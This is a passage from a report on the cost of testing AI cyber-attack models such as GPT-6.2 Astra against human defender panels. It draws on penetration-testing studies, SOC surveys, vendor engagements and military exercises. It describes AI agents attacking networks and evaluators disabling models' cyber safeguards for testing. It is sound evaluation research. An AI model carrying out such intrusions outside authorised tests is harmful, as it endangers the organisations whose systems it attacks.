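| Run length | 5.3 hours | 42.6 hours | $1,400 to $11,600 |
| Defenders on watch | 2 | 6 | $2,800 to $8,400 |
| Pay | lowest tenth, $53 an hour | highest tenth, $140 an hour | $2,400 to $6,500 |
| Who supplies the analysts | evaluator, $91 | outside provider, $180 | $4,200 to $8,300 |
| Benefit share | 30.0% | 35.6% | $4,100 to $4,400 |

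Run length affects the price of a trial most. The high case, the median GPT-6 Astra run, is eight times as long as the low case, the fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out only a few months later. Plausible panel sizes vary about threefold. These ranges multiply, so two of the evaluator's own analysts on the fastest run would cost about $1,000, while six outside analysts on a median GPT-6 Astra run would cost about $46,000.

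The evaluator chooses the panel's size but not the run length, and each extra seat on a median GPT-6.2 Astra run costs $1,400. The fastest run fits inside a single shift, so it would need only three people, with no handover and no one working overnight. Shorter runs therefore reduce the difficulty of staffing more than they reduce the cost.

An eight-hour limit would fix the cost of a trial at about $2,200 for 24 defender-hours. But half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or longer, so at least half of the attacks would still be under way at the limit, even if the defenders did nothing to slow them. The evaluator would know how far each attack had got after eight hours, but would have to guess how it would have ended.

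Hiring better analysts adds less to the price of a trial than paying for more hours. An analyst in the best-paid tenth costs at least $140 an hour with benefits. Three of them would add about $2,300 to the median GPT-6.2 Astra trial, while three average analysts facing GPT-6 Astra instead would add $7,400. High pay doesn't prove that an analyst is good at spotting intruders, and some of the best-paid probably haven't reviewed alerts in years. An evaluator that can find good analysts should still probably pay what they ask and save money by limiting the hours.

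### Where the estimate could be wrong

The run lengths in this example come from runs on an undefended network. If the panel permanently shuts the attacker out at hour four, the trial uses 12 defender-hours and costs about $1,100 in defenders' time. If the panel slows the attacker to a third of its speed, as AI defenders did in one *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* scenario, a median GPT-6.2 Astra run would last 46 hours and cost $12,600 in defenders' time.

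Perhaps more likely, a panel would shorten some trials and lengthen others. If half of the trials ended at hour four and the other half took three times the usual length, the average trial would cost about $6,900, more than an estimate based on undefended run lengths. A panel is most expensive when it slows the model without stopping it. The cost also depends on the rules, because a model that loses its first account may come back through a second one, and the evaluator has to decide beforehand when a defender has won.

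Medians are also a poor basis for a budget, because the total bill depends on the mean, and a few very long runs can pull the mean well above the median. Suppose the faster half of the runs averaged 10 hours and the slower half 30. The median could still be 15.4 hours, but the mean would be 20, and defender time for the average trial would cost about $5,500 instead of $4,200.

Mathur gives the $168 and $429 as costs per successful run, and a successful attack ends when the model reaches its goal. A model that can't find a way in, as GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't, keeps trying until it runs out of tokens or time. With a 48-hour limit, three defenders would spend 144 hours watching a failed attack, at a cost of about $13,100. Testing a weak model against people could therefore cost more than testing a strong one, even though the evaluator could have got the same result from an undefended run. It makes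 sense to try a model on the undefended range first and call in the panel only if the model makes progress.

Wage statistics also leave out the time spent recruiting defenders. Each of the six defenders in the GPT-6.2 Astra example works about eight hours, so if the evaluator's staff spend ten hours finding, vetting, contracting and scheduling each one, the administration takes longer than the defending. Vetting is unlikely to be quick. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for its tests. A panel in such a test would spend a day or two watching an unrestricted attacker at work, possibly before the public knew that the model existed.

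Analysts are in short supply, although the evidence is less dramatic than the industry's complaints. In the 2026 survey, lack of skilled staff was the most common answer to what holds a SOC back, but only 14% of respondents chose it. In a separate survey by Crowley, security executives named people as the main limit on what they could fund, citing headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of analyst jobs to grow by 21% from 192,900 in 2025 to 2035, with about 14,100 openings a year.

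Short engagements are also unusual for defenders. In Crowley's 2025 survey, 177 respondents said that their organisation outsourced red-team work entirely, and 169 said that it kept the work in-house. For security monitoring, 38 outsourced entirely and 270 kept it in-house. Companies often hire attackers for a single project, but they mostly employ their defenders or pay a provider to share the work all year. An evaluator who wants a blue team for two days may find few firms with a set price for that, and the $180 rate could be too low.

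SOC managers might release analysts for less than their time is worth if the managers counted practice against a leading AI attacker as training. Training slightly outranked money when the 2026 survey asked what works best to keep SOC staff: 26% of respondents chose meaningful work, 24% career progression, 16% training and 14% money. Those answers are about staying in a job, however, which is a different decision from joining a two-day panel.

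The right analysts for the panel depend on what the evaluator wants to know. To learn whether a model could get past a typical company, the evaluator should hire typical analysts, at roughly the median wage. If the worry is an attack on a bank or a power grid, the panel should resemble the defenders there, and the price moves towards the $140 end. Crowley's 2025 survey found that staff most often stay in a SOC for three to five years, so a panel of people hired last month would understate what such a team can do, even if they all earned the median wage.

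Even the right analysts would have fewer clues than usual on a range like Zero Energy. In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents said that reports from users trigger a response from their SOC, nearly as many as the 78% who named automatic SIEM alerts. Zero Energy has no users, so nobody would report a locked account or a strange window. The evaluator could pay one more person to play the company's staff, which would add about $1,400 for the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, the same as a fourth defender.

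Professional analysts would probably expect to bring their own AI tools. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of the SOC's work. If each of the three defenders had an assistant that used tokens as fast as the attacker does, the panel would cost about $306 an hour instead of $273. If the assistants let two people do the work of three, it would cost about $204. Crowley worries that analysts will accept output they lack the expertise to challenge. If that happened during a trial, the smaller panel would cost less but defend less well.

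## Recruiting professionals: paid experiments and tests on working security teams

The $180 contract rate used above is a guess at what a security firm would charge. Some researchers have recruited security professionals for a day or two, and their experience is a better guide. Only part of it applies to a defender panel, because most of these researchers wanted attackers.

### Ten penetration testers on a university network

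A penetration tester is a professional who attacks a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten of them alongside several AI agents on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built, came second overall, behind one of the testers.

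Lin and colleagues recruited by word of mouth, through calls in cybersecurity communities and through professional organisations. Candidates filled in a questionnaire about their education, their certificates and the software flaws they had published, and the researchers chose ten. The paper doesn't give the number of applicants or dropouts, so it is hard to tell whether they could easily have recruited more. The researchers attribute the small sample to logistics, and it left them with too little data for useful statistical tests.

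Each participant received a flat $2,000 for at least ten hours of work, or at most $200 an hour. The paper puts the average American penetration tester's salary at $125,034, or about $60 an hour, close to the $62 median for security analysts. The participants therefore earned up to three times an ordinary wage. If analysts wanted the same premium, filling three defender positions with outsiders on a median GPT-6.2 Astra run would cost about $9,200, against the $8,300 estimated above. Paying each person a flat $2,000 could cost more, about $12,000, because covering those positions takes six people working about eight hours each.

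The main cost comparison in the ARTEMIS paper is $18 an hour for the cheaper version of the agent against $60 an hour for a professional, but the $60 is based on salary. The researchers actually paid about $182 for ten hours of the agent and $2,000 for ten hours of a professional's work.

Participants were each paid the same $2,000, but their scores, which combined the severity and technical difficulty of each flaw, ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. Time spent typing did not predict success. Because a panel has only three or four members, one poor choice could weaken it a great deal. The top scorer had studied the university's public-facing systems before receiving a machine from the researchers. An analyst might similarly read everything published about a test range, so the evaluator would have to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

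The study required work beyond paying fees. Participants read the university's disclosure policy, consented to screen recording and joined a video briefing, and each got a virtual machine that logged their work. During the AI runs, a researcher watched the agent at all times and could stop it, while someone from the IT department monitored the network.

That IT department was the closest thing the study had to a defender panel, but it knew about the test and approved actions it would otherwise have blocked, which let the ten professionals continue their attacks. Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation.

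### Studies with more than a hundred participants

Researchers can recruit professionals in much larger numbers. *The Tularosa Study* (Divis, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes an American experiment on deception in which over 130 red teamers tried to penetrate a network over two days. The researchers varied whether the network used deception, such as decoy machines, and whether they told participants to expect it. If the split was even, each of the four combinations had about 35 people.

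Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues report in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* that 138 professional penetration testers took part in a full-day exercise. Some of the researchers worked for US government laboratories, including a naval one, which may have helped them recruit so many professionals. At the $2,000 per person that Lin and colleagues paid, a study of this size would cost $276,000 in fees alone.

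The defence in the Tularosa study consisted of decoys and warnings. Nobody was watching the attackers and shutting off their access, so the study provides evidence about recruiting people for a day but little about how a security team would have coped.

AISI paid RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, for a large trial of how much AI helps less skilled people to hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. All of them acted as attackers, half with AI tools and half without.

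The AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest of three attacks, novices with AI succeeded 18 percentage points more often than novices without it. The gap for technical participants was 5 points, and the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks. The model refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, which slowed them down. A defender who relies on a commercial AI assistant could also be slowed by refusals during an attack.

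RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, at a total cost of under $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers concluded that future tests need active defenders. They expect such tests to be "significantly more complex and expensive" to arrange and to depend on the defenders' skill.

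The next table shows how many defended trials each study's working time would cover, at 46 defender-hours per trial (three people watching a median GPT-6.2 Astra run). It counts Tularosa's full day as eight hours.

| Study | Participants | Hours each | Total hours | Defended trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 10 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Tularosa | 138 | 8 | 1,104 | 24 |
| RAND | 157 | 8 | 1,256 | 27 |

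At least twice, researchers have found enough people to staff a fair number of defended trials. But most of RAND's participants were unsuitable for a panel. The study also had five months to work through its participants, whereas AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What carries over to defenders

The channels used to recruit penetration testers would probably work for defenders too, since analysts and penetration testers belong to many of the same communities and professional bodies. Participants in the ARTEMIS study had four days of network access and could fit ten hours of work around a job, but defenders have to be on watch whenever the model attacks, overnight if necessary.

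The screening used in paid studies of cyber skills would also work well for defender panels. The software company GrammaTech recruited people for one such study, and its *Cyber Security Study Stage 3 Released* describes a 20-minute skills test that lets both the company and the applicant decide whether to continue. An evaluator could give analysts 20 minutes with a sample of logs before offering them a shift. Even at $200 an hour, the test would cost about $67 a person.

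GrammaTech's method of paying per objective would be harder to copy for defenders. An earlier stage of its study paid $5 to $75 for each objective completed, plus a baseline of $150 connected with the psychological part of the study. Stage 4 lowered the top payment to $30 (*Cybersecurity Study Stage 4 Released*). Each objective took 30 to 60 minutes, so the $75 objectives paid $75 to $150 an hour and the $5 objectives paid $5 to $10. Payment by result is easy to settle for attackers because they either complete an objective or don't. Defenders paid for every intrusion they report would have a reason to report everything, and those paid for keeping the attacker out would have a reason to disconnect much of the network. A flat fee per shift avoids both problems, but it also pays people who aren't trying.

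RAND's results also show that when nearly every participant fails a challenge, researchers can't tell which participants were better. Similarly, a panel far too weak for its attacker would lose to every model in the same way, and the evaluator would learn no more than from an undefended run. A cheap pilot trial against an older model would reveal this weakness before the expensive trials begin.

Cyberbit (2026), a company that sells simulated attacks as practice for working SOC teams, collected results from more than 1,600 team exercises between January 2025 and June 2026. The median time to detect an attack was 62 minutes, and the median time from detection to first response was 71 minutes. Together these suggest a total of a little over two hours, though medians don't add exactly. The fastest Zero Energy run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that noticed the attack and worked at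 these typical speeds would have started to respond before the halfway point.

Median detection time varied widely across organisations and types of exercise, from 23 minutes to 169. Among 199 analysts at 19 organisations, no one person's presence made a large difference to a team's performance, which suggests that paying extra for one star analyst may waste money. But these analysts already worked with people they knew, and a strong leader might matter more among strangers.

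Cyberbit also found that 13 of 18 teams detected attacks faster in later rounds of practice at the same level of difficulty. If practice made no difference and each team were equally likely to speed up or slow down, 13 or more would speed up about 5% of the time. The result is suggestive, but Cyberbit sells this kind of training and so has an interest in showing that practice helps. If the result is right, a team will carry what it learns from one model's test into the next.

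### AI attackers against working security teams

Security companies have begun to test AI attackers against professional network defenders, which public evaluators haven't done. In a three-day engagement that Armadin (2026) announced on 3 August, the company's AI agents attacked the real systems of what it calls "a leading global institution". They attacked from both outside and inside, starting without any passwords. TENEX.ai, which monitors other firms' networks, ran the defence.

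Armadin reports 26,000 agents, 17 million offensive actions and 38 validated attack paths. The institution's security tools produced 101,169 alerts, and TENEX.ai's system triaged all of them. Its AI agents traced the attacker through 231 billion recorded events, while human analysts directed the investigation and were responsible for every decision to escalate. At one minute an alert, people alone would have needed 1,686 hours for the triage, or 23 analysts on duty at all times during the three days. Grouping related alerts would cut that considerably, since the attacker's activity set off only 89 different alerting rules, but three people still could not have done the triage alone.

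The companies estimate that a five-person team would have needed 2,400 hours, or about four months, to reconstruct the attack by hand. Five people working 40 hours a week would finish in 12 weeks, so the four-month estimate is right only if each person spends about 28 hours a week on the task. At the employee rate of $91 an hour, the work would cost about $218,000.

That estimate covers a complete history of all 38 attack paths, including which of the attacker's actions could be proved from the records. A defender panel only needs to understand an attack well enough to stop it, which usually takes much less work. Three analysts on watch for the whole three days would use 216 defender-hours and cost about $19,700, less than a tenth of the estimate.

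The announcement omits the fee and the number of analysts. The institution presumably paid, but both companies may have charged less because the engagement also gave them publicity. They report how much of the attack TENEX.ai reconstructed, but not how many of the 38 paths the defenders closed during the attack. There was no undefended run for comparison, so nobody can tell how much further the agents would have got without defenders. The companies also chose which engagement to publicise, and a client whose defenders had failed badly might well have refused permission.

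In October, the Russian security company Positive Technologies held an exercise called Standoff on a virtual network, with human and AI attackers. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, describes corporate security teams from government, banking, retail, telecoms and other sectors investigating the attacks for eight hours. They had to trace each attack from its entry point to its goal and determine whether a person or an AI agent was behind it. Requiring them to identify the type of attacker is useful because defenders who know they face an AI might look only for behavior typical of one.

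Points depended on technical accuracy and on the damage to an imaginary business. The organisers weighted complete evidence more heavily in leaks of personal data and speed more heavily in sabotage of equipment. The winning team, NullSec, preserved the most profit. An evaluator could use the same scoring to penalise needless shutdowns.

The defenders came from companies that presumably kept paying their wages, and the organiser supplied the network. Each employer gave up a working day for each person it sent. Positive Technologies also entered its own product, MaxPatrol O2, which investigates attacks automatically. The company published no comparable score for the product, so its performance can't be compared with that of the human teams. The published results rank the teams on the whole exercise and don't separate attacks by AI from attacks by people.

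The AI attackers may not have been very strong either. In a September trial by Standoff 365 and the training company CyberED, only 33 of 310 agents completed the full chain of attack steps. If October's agents were similar, a team's success against them would be weak evidence of how it would do against GPT-6.2 Astra, which finished all 12 of its attempts on a much harder network.

### Hiring individuals or borrowing a team

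The ten people in the ARTEMIS study worked alone, so the researchers could recruit them one at a time. An evaluator can recruit defenders the same way without a whole company's approval, though some analysts would need their employer's permission to take outside work. Defenders recruited this way are strangers to one another and may never have used the tools they are given, so somebody has to decide who watches the queue, who investigates and who is allowed to disable an administrator's account.

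A working security team already has its own habits for handing over at the end of a shift, and its members know which colleague to call about a strange server. If the evaluator writes rules for these things for a hired panel, the trial partly tests those rules. A day of training can teach panel members how to use the tools, but probably not when to trust each other's judgement.

Much of a team's skill comes from knowing its own network, however, and a team moved to a test range can't use that knowledge and may not have its usual tools. It might therefore do worse there than at work, though still better than six strangers.

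Testing a team on its own network, as Armadin did, preserves the defenders' knowledge of their systems and avoids the cost of building a range. It also exposes real systems to attack. Armadin says that every action its agents took passed through a control layer, with a safety model supervising. Few companies would allow a model with its safeguards switched off, like those in AISI's tests, onto their networks. The controls that make a live test acceptable also limit what the attacker can do.

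Borrowing a team requires the employer's consent, and an employer has several reasons to refuse. A SOC of ten people that lends six to a trial has four left, fewer than the 4.7 needed to keep one seat filled around the clock. It could cover a day or two with overtime, or bring in an outside provider. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* reports an estimate from ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, that analysts spend 68% of their day on reactive triage and gathering data by hand. By that estimate, lending an analyst for an eight-hour shift leaves about five and a half hours of that work for someone else.

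Employers also risk embarrassment. Armadin's client stayed anonymous, and an evaluator that wants to borrow a company's SOC would probably have to promise anonymity too. In return, the employer gets a list of weaknesses to fix as well as the practice. Some employers already pay for something similar. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* describes a commercial range where companies can run such comparisons. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model has something to offer these companies and might get a team for little or no fee.

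### When there is only one team

A borrowed team costs so much to arrange that an evaluator may use only one. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a comparison that shows how misleading results from a single team could be. The agency's red team attacked two organisations at the same time. According to *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026), both had asked for the test.

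At a water utility, three employees clicked a malicious link. The SOC examined the alerts and cut off the three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At a government organisation, the red team took over the domain and reached sensitive systems, and the SOC never responded. It had received low- and medium-severity alerts, but they were hidden among thousands of false alarms. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

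The reasons were mostly organisational rather than a lack of software. The government organisation had several SOCs that couldn't see each other's tools. Its analysts had no written procedure for escalating a problem, so they tended to wait. In one case they examined a server that the red team had used, couldn't find out who owned it, and closed the alert as a false positive. An evaluator's newly hired panel would start with some of the same weaknesses. A one-page procedure saying who may disconnect what would be a cheap precaution.

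The attacks in the two tests differed, which may explain some of the gap between the teams. At the government organisation, the red team sent its phishing emails from a trusted internal address, while at the water utility the attack set off a plainer alert, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). The gap is still very large, and because CISA published only two cases, it is unclear which is closer to the usual SOC.

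An evaluator who had tested an AI model against only the water utility's team might have reported that competent defenders catch it within minutes. Against only the government team, the same model would have looked unstoppable. Repeating the trial with the same team wouldn't correct either impression, because the team would have the same habits and gaps each time.

A short calculation shows the size of the problem. Take an invented world in which half of all SOCs resemble the water utility's and stop a model nine times in ten, while the other half stop it one time in ten. The model's average success rate is then 50%. If an evaluator runs *N* trials, divided equally among *k* teams chosen at random, the typical error in the estimated rate (the standard error) is

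√(0.4² ÷ *k* + 0.09 ÷ *N*)

The 0.4 is how far each kind of team is from the average, and the 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) is the variance between trials with the same team. Running more trials per team reduces only the contribution of the 0.09. The costs below assume $4,200 a trial for three defenders at the employee rate, plus $4,400 to train each team.

| Teams | Trials per team | Typical error, percentage points | Defenders and training |
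|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 41 | $54,800 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 | $59,200 |
| 4 | 3 | 22 | $68,000 |
| 12 | 1 | 14 | $103,200 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | $424,400 |

A hundred trials with one team give barely more information than twelve and cost nearly eight times as much. Splitting the twelve trials among four teams halves the error for an extra $13,200 and limits how much each team learns about the network. Real SOCs surely vary less neatly than in this calculation, and extra teams would help less if the SOCs were more alike. The table also excludes the work of finding four teams and persuading their employers, which might be the larger obstacle.

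CISA also learned more from a single team by continuing a test after the water utility's SOC had shut the attackers out. Staff who knew about the test gave the red team access to a machine inside, as if the first break-in had gone unnoticed. The red team then took over the domain, helped by a password stored in plain text, and the SOC caught it again near the systems that control physical equipment. If the test had ended after the first twenty minutes, the utility would have recorded a successful defense and left the password exposed.

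If a panel evicts an AI attacker early, an evaluator could likewise restart the model from a point further inside the network while the defenders are still on shift. This would use hours the evaluator has already booked, but the defenders would now be on their guard, so the evaluator would have to report the first eviction and the second attempt separately.

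## Military exercises: large teams on a fixed calendar

An evaluator who wants to test a model against a dozen security teams has to persuade a dozen employers to take part. Armed forces already bring that many teams together every year to practise defending networks, and they pay for the teams' time, the network and the staff who run the exercise. But the organisers choose the dates and rules to suit training.

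### Defence Cyber Marvel in person-days

Defence Cyber Marvel is the UK Ministry of Defence's main cyber exercise. Garside describes the latest edition in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, written for Elastic, a software company that supplied the defenders' monitoring tools. Blue teams protected military networks in a fictional Indo-Pacific crisis while red teams attacked them. A white team scored each blue team on keeping systems available, detecting attacks, reporting incidents and restoring what had broken.

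The exercise ran for five days (9 to 13 February) on more than 5,000 virtual systems. Over 2,500 people from 29 countries took part in up to 40 teams (UK Government's *UK to lead multinational cyber defence exercise from Singapore* gives 36). More than 600 people staffed exercise control in Singapore, and the blue teams connected from their own locations.

A typical team had around 20 people, usually ten from each of two units, according to the Royal Corps of Signals' *Cyber warfare is not a future risk, but a present reality* (2026). Over five days, its defenders put in about 100 person-days. Multiplying 2,500 people by five days gives 12,500 person-days, or some 310 for each of 40 teams, about three times as much.

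| Group | People | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Blue teams (40 teams of 20) | 800 | 4,000 |
| Exercise control | 600 | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 1,100 | 5,500 |
| Total | 2,500 | 12,500 |

"Everyone else" presumably means red teams, industry partners, support staff and the extra members of any larger blue teams. Defence Cyber Marvel had three people in exercise control for every four defenders (second row), while the Zero Energy estimate above allowed one for every three. A 40-team exercise with a political storyline needs more control staff than a single trial, but one person for every three defenders may still be too few.

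The 100 person-days also leave out preparation. Garside mentions optional training with instructors and connection checks before the start. For the second edition, more than 750 specialists trained for 12 months, according to International Business Times UK's *British Army organises major Western European cyber warfare exercise*. They almost certainly did not train full-time, but even one day a month would add 240 person-days for a team of 20, more than twice the total for the exercise itself.

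At eight hours a day, one team's five days of play add up to 800 defender-hours. That would be enough for 17 trials with three defenders each against GPT-6.2 Astra, at its median speed on Zero Energy.

### Locked Shields and its rehearsal

Locked Shields is larger and shorter. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, has run it since 2010. In April 2026, more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, in 16 teams, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Over two days they defended a fictional country's power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and elections against about 8,000 attacks.

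NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) gives a count of nearly 4,000 participants. Divided among 16 teams, that is at most 250 per team, because the count may include organisers. Many team members never look at an alert, since teams also have to handle international law, press questions, forensics and decisions at national level.

If the 8,000 attacks were spread evenly across the teams, each team faced 500, or about 30 an hour over two eight-hour days. Defenders might miss an AI attacker added to that traffic because they were busy with other attacks. The organisers would also need to label the AI's actions in the records to know which alerts it had caused.

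The two days of play follow a rehearsal and a training phase. In March, 16 other blue teams faced about 6,000 attacks in a final rehearsal called the Partners' Run, writes Mauno Pihelgas, who took part for the software company Dynatrace. Training for the main event ran from 13 to 21 April, and play followed on 22 and 23 April, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026*.

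Virtue reports in *Maryland cyber personnel strengthen collective defense during NATO Exercise Locked Shields 26* that twelve airmen from Maryland were away even longer, from 11 to 25 April. If all twelve were committed for those 15 days, they used 180 person-days for 24 person-days of play.

Other exercises fill some of the rest of the year. The next table multiplies the number of participants by the number of weekdays between the first and last day, so it overstates the total if some people attended only part of the time.

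| Exercise | Dates | Participants | Weekdays | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Cyber Marvel | 9–13 February 2026 | 2,500 | 5 | 12,500 |
| Locked Shields | 22–23 April 2026 | 4,000 | 2 | 8,000 |
| Cyber Shield | 12–25 July 2026 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Cyber Flag | 13–31 July 2026 | 600 | 15 | 9,000 |
| Crossed Swords | 2–6 November 2026 | 250 | 5 | 1,250 |
| Cyber Coalition | 28 November–4 December 2025 | 1,300 | 5 | 6,500 |

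Cyber Shield and Cyber Flag are American exercises that include foreign participants, and Cyber Coalition is a NATO exercise. The figures for Cyber Shield come from Bennet's *More Than 1,000 Personnel From 23 Nations Take Part in Cyber Shield* (2026), and those for Cyber Coalition come from Fiorenza's *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025*.

### AI agents in the exercises

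Crossed Swords, which CCDCOE also runs, is the smallest of the six exercises and has gone furthest in bringing AI into its training. The 2026 edition had more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to Teige (2026) in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*. Unlike Locked Shields, it trains people to attack as well as defend. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes the new AI element as part of the offensive training.

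In that part of the exercise, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. They used Daybreak, which gives vetted users access to OpenAI's security models for authorised work such as reviewing code and investigating suspicious activity. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) adds that the organisers emphasised keeping humans in charge.

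Participants in the training course built their own agents, so the results depended on their skill as well as on the model. If people approved or redirected an agent's actions, the results depended on them too. To measure the model's own ability against a defender panel, an evaluator would have to fix the model version and its instructions, let it attack without help and record how far it got against each blue team. The same model would also have to attack an undefended copy of the network. Neither Yeni Şafak nor Help Net Security reports any scores from Crossed Swords.

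Cyber Flag came closer. The organisers expanded their use of AI to imitate the fictional enemy while more than 600 people practised on the simulated networks, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM conducts annual Cyber Flag exercise, gathers military cyber leaders* (2026), so real defenders faced attacks that AI had at least helped to produce. Cyber Command did not say whether the AI chose the targets and ran the tools itself or only helped human attackers plan. Its account also has no success rates or detection times, though Cyber Command may well have kept such figures for internal use. Without published figures, an outside evaluator can't tell whether the AI was harder to stop than a human red team, or even whether anyone compared the two.

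An earlier experiment at Crossed Swords did compare work with and without AI, but only for planning. In *Exercise Crossed Swords*, Dall and Hladky (2025) describe how participants planned operations first without AI and then with it, using openly available models on a server with limited computing power. They report that results which would have taken hours came back in seconds, though an expert still had to check them. The participants already knew the scenario when they used the AI, which would have made the second round faster anyway.

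Much of the AI at these exercises has supported the defenders. A research team that includes Pihelgas has tried AI agents at Locked Shields for sorting alerts and setting priorities. Roke's *Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 Report* (2026) lists threat detection and deception among the uses of AI at the British exercise. Alias Robotics, the company behind the agent framework described earlier, claims in *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* to have run "semi-autonomous defense systems" at Locked Shields 2026. It also presented its technology at Crossed Swords, according to Alea's *Alias Roboticsen AA erabili dute NATOren azken ziberdefentsa ariketetan*. Roke and Alias Robotics are both suppliers and have a commercial interest in how this technology is seen.

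Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that US Army officials and technology executives also discussed AI defenders in April. They talked through a hypothetical Pacific crisis without attacking a network. Such a discussion can help commanders decide who should be allowed to switch on an AI defender, but it can't measure how well the defender works.

More blue teams are using AI tools, which makes a military panel harder to describe. If half the teams at an exercise have AI agents sorting their alerts, an evaluator has to record which teams have them, because a difference between two teams may come from their software.

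### The price of a service member's day

The US Department of Defense publishes a composite pay rate for each rank, an average annual cost that includes allowances and retirement contributions as well as basic pay. Dividing it by the days a person works in a year gives their daily cost. For example, a rate of $110,000 and 220 working days give a daily cost of $500.

Both numbers are round assumptions, and an evaluator who knows the ranks on a team should replace them with the published rates. The total is proportional to the daily rate, so the 100 person-days that one Defence Cyber Marvel team spent on the exercise cost $40,000 at $400 a day and $80,000 at $800.

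| What taxpayers buy, at an assumed $500 a day | Person-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One blue team, five days of play | 100 | $50,000 |
| The same team's preparation, at one day a month | 240 | $120,000 |
| All 40 blue teams, five days of play | 4,000 | $2.0 million |
| The whole exercise, everyone present | 12,500 | $6.25 million |

The table leaves out flights, hotels and the range. It also treats everyone as a member of the armed forces, although some participants in Defence Cyber Marvel and Locked Shields are not. A CCDCOE representative told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*) that participants generally come from the military, government and the private sector. A bank that sends an analyst pays that person's wages, so some of the cost falls outside any defence budget.

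An evaluator invited to bring an AI attacker would pay almost none of this cost. If the model attacked each of the 40 teams once, at the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra used in a median Zero Energy run, model usage would cost about $6,700. Having one of the evaluator's engineers spend four weeks connecting the model to the range, at the $91 employee rate, would bring the total to about $21,000, or $530 per team.

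If each attack takes two days of play, the 800 defenders spend 1,600 person-days on it, which costs taxpayers $800,000. Exercise control for those two days costs another $600,000. The evaluator's share of the total cost is about 1.5%.

Taxpayers lose little of that if the model only carries out attacks that a human red team would otherwise have made. If the organisers add a day to fit the model in, the defenders and exercise control cost an extra $700,000, and the organisers could reasonably ask the evaluator to pay part of it.

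Large teams also use more labor than a hired panel. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasts about two working days, so a team of 20 spends 40 person-days on it, which costs $20,000 at the assumed rate. Three hired analysts cost $4,200 for the same run. An evaluator who had to pay soldiers by the day would probably use a team of three instead of 20.

### Rules written for training

Most of these exercises happen once a year, and their dates aren't changed to fit a model's testing schedule. Crossed Swords 2026 ended four days before AISI began its four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Locked Shields effectively has two dates, because an evaluator could use the Partners' Run in March to check that the model connects to the range and stays within the rules.

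The length of play is fixed too. At eight hours a day, Locked Shields would last 16 hours and Defence Cyber Marvel 40. GPT-6 Astra's median run of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a model of that speed might not finish at either exercise, even with no defenders opposing it.

An exercise's purpose can affect how hard its network is to attack. At Defence Cyber Marvel, Elastic's endpoint protection could report malicious activity but not block it. The organisers switched off its memory scanning because it would have found most of the red teams' hidden software. They let the blue teams use the full protection only near the end, after the red teams had a strong foothold.

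These rules are sensible for an exercise, because defenders learn nothing from an attack that fails in the first minute, but they are a problem for an evaluator. If an AI attacker got in on Monday, it would have succeeded partly because the organisers had limited the network's protection. Zero Energy had its endpoint protection running, so it would be the harder network to break into in that respect. An evaluator could ask for full protection in the model's trials, but the blue teams would then be training under two sets of rules.

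In other exercises, teams are meant to help one another. The director of Cyber Coalition, quoted in the military journal The Watch, contrasts it with exercises about winning a trophy and describes it as "nations helping nations". If one team spots the AI attacker and warns the others, their results are no longer independent, and twenty successful defences may all stem from one analyst's discovery. Even at Locked Shields, which is a competition, the 2025 scoring rewarded collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025).

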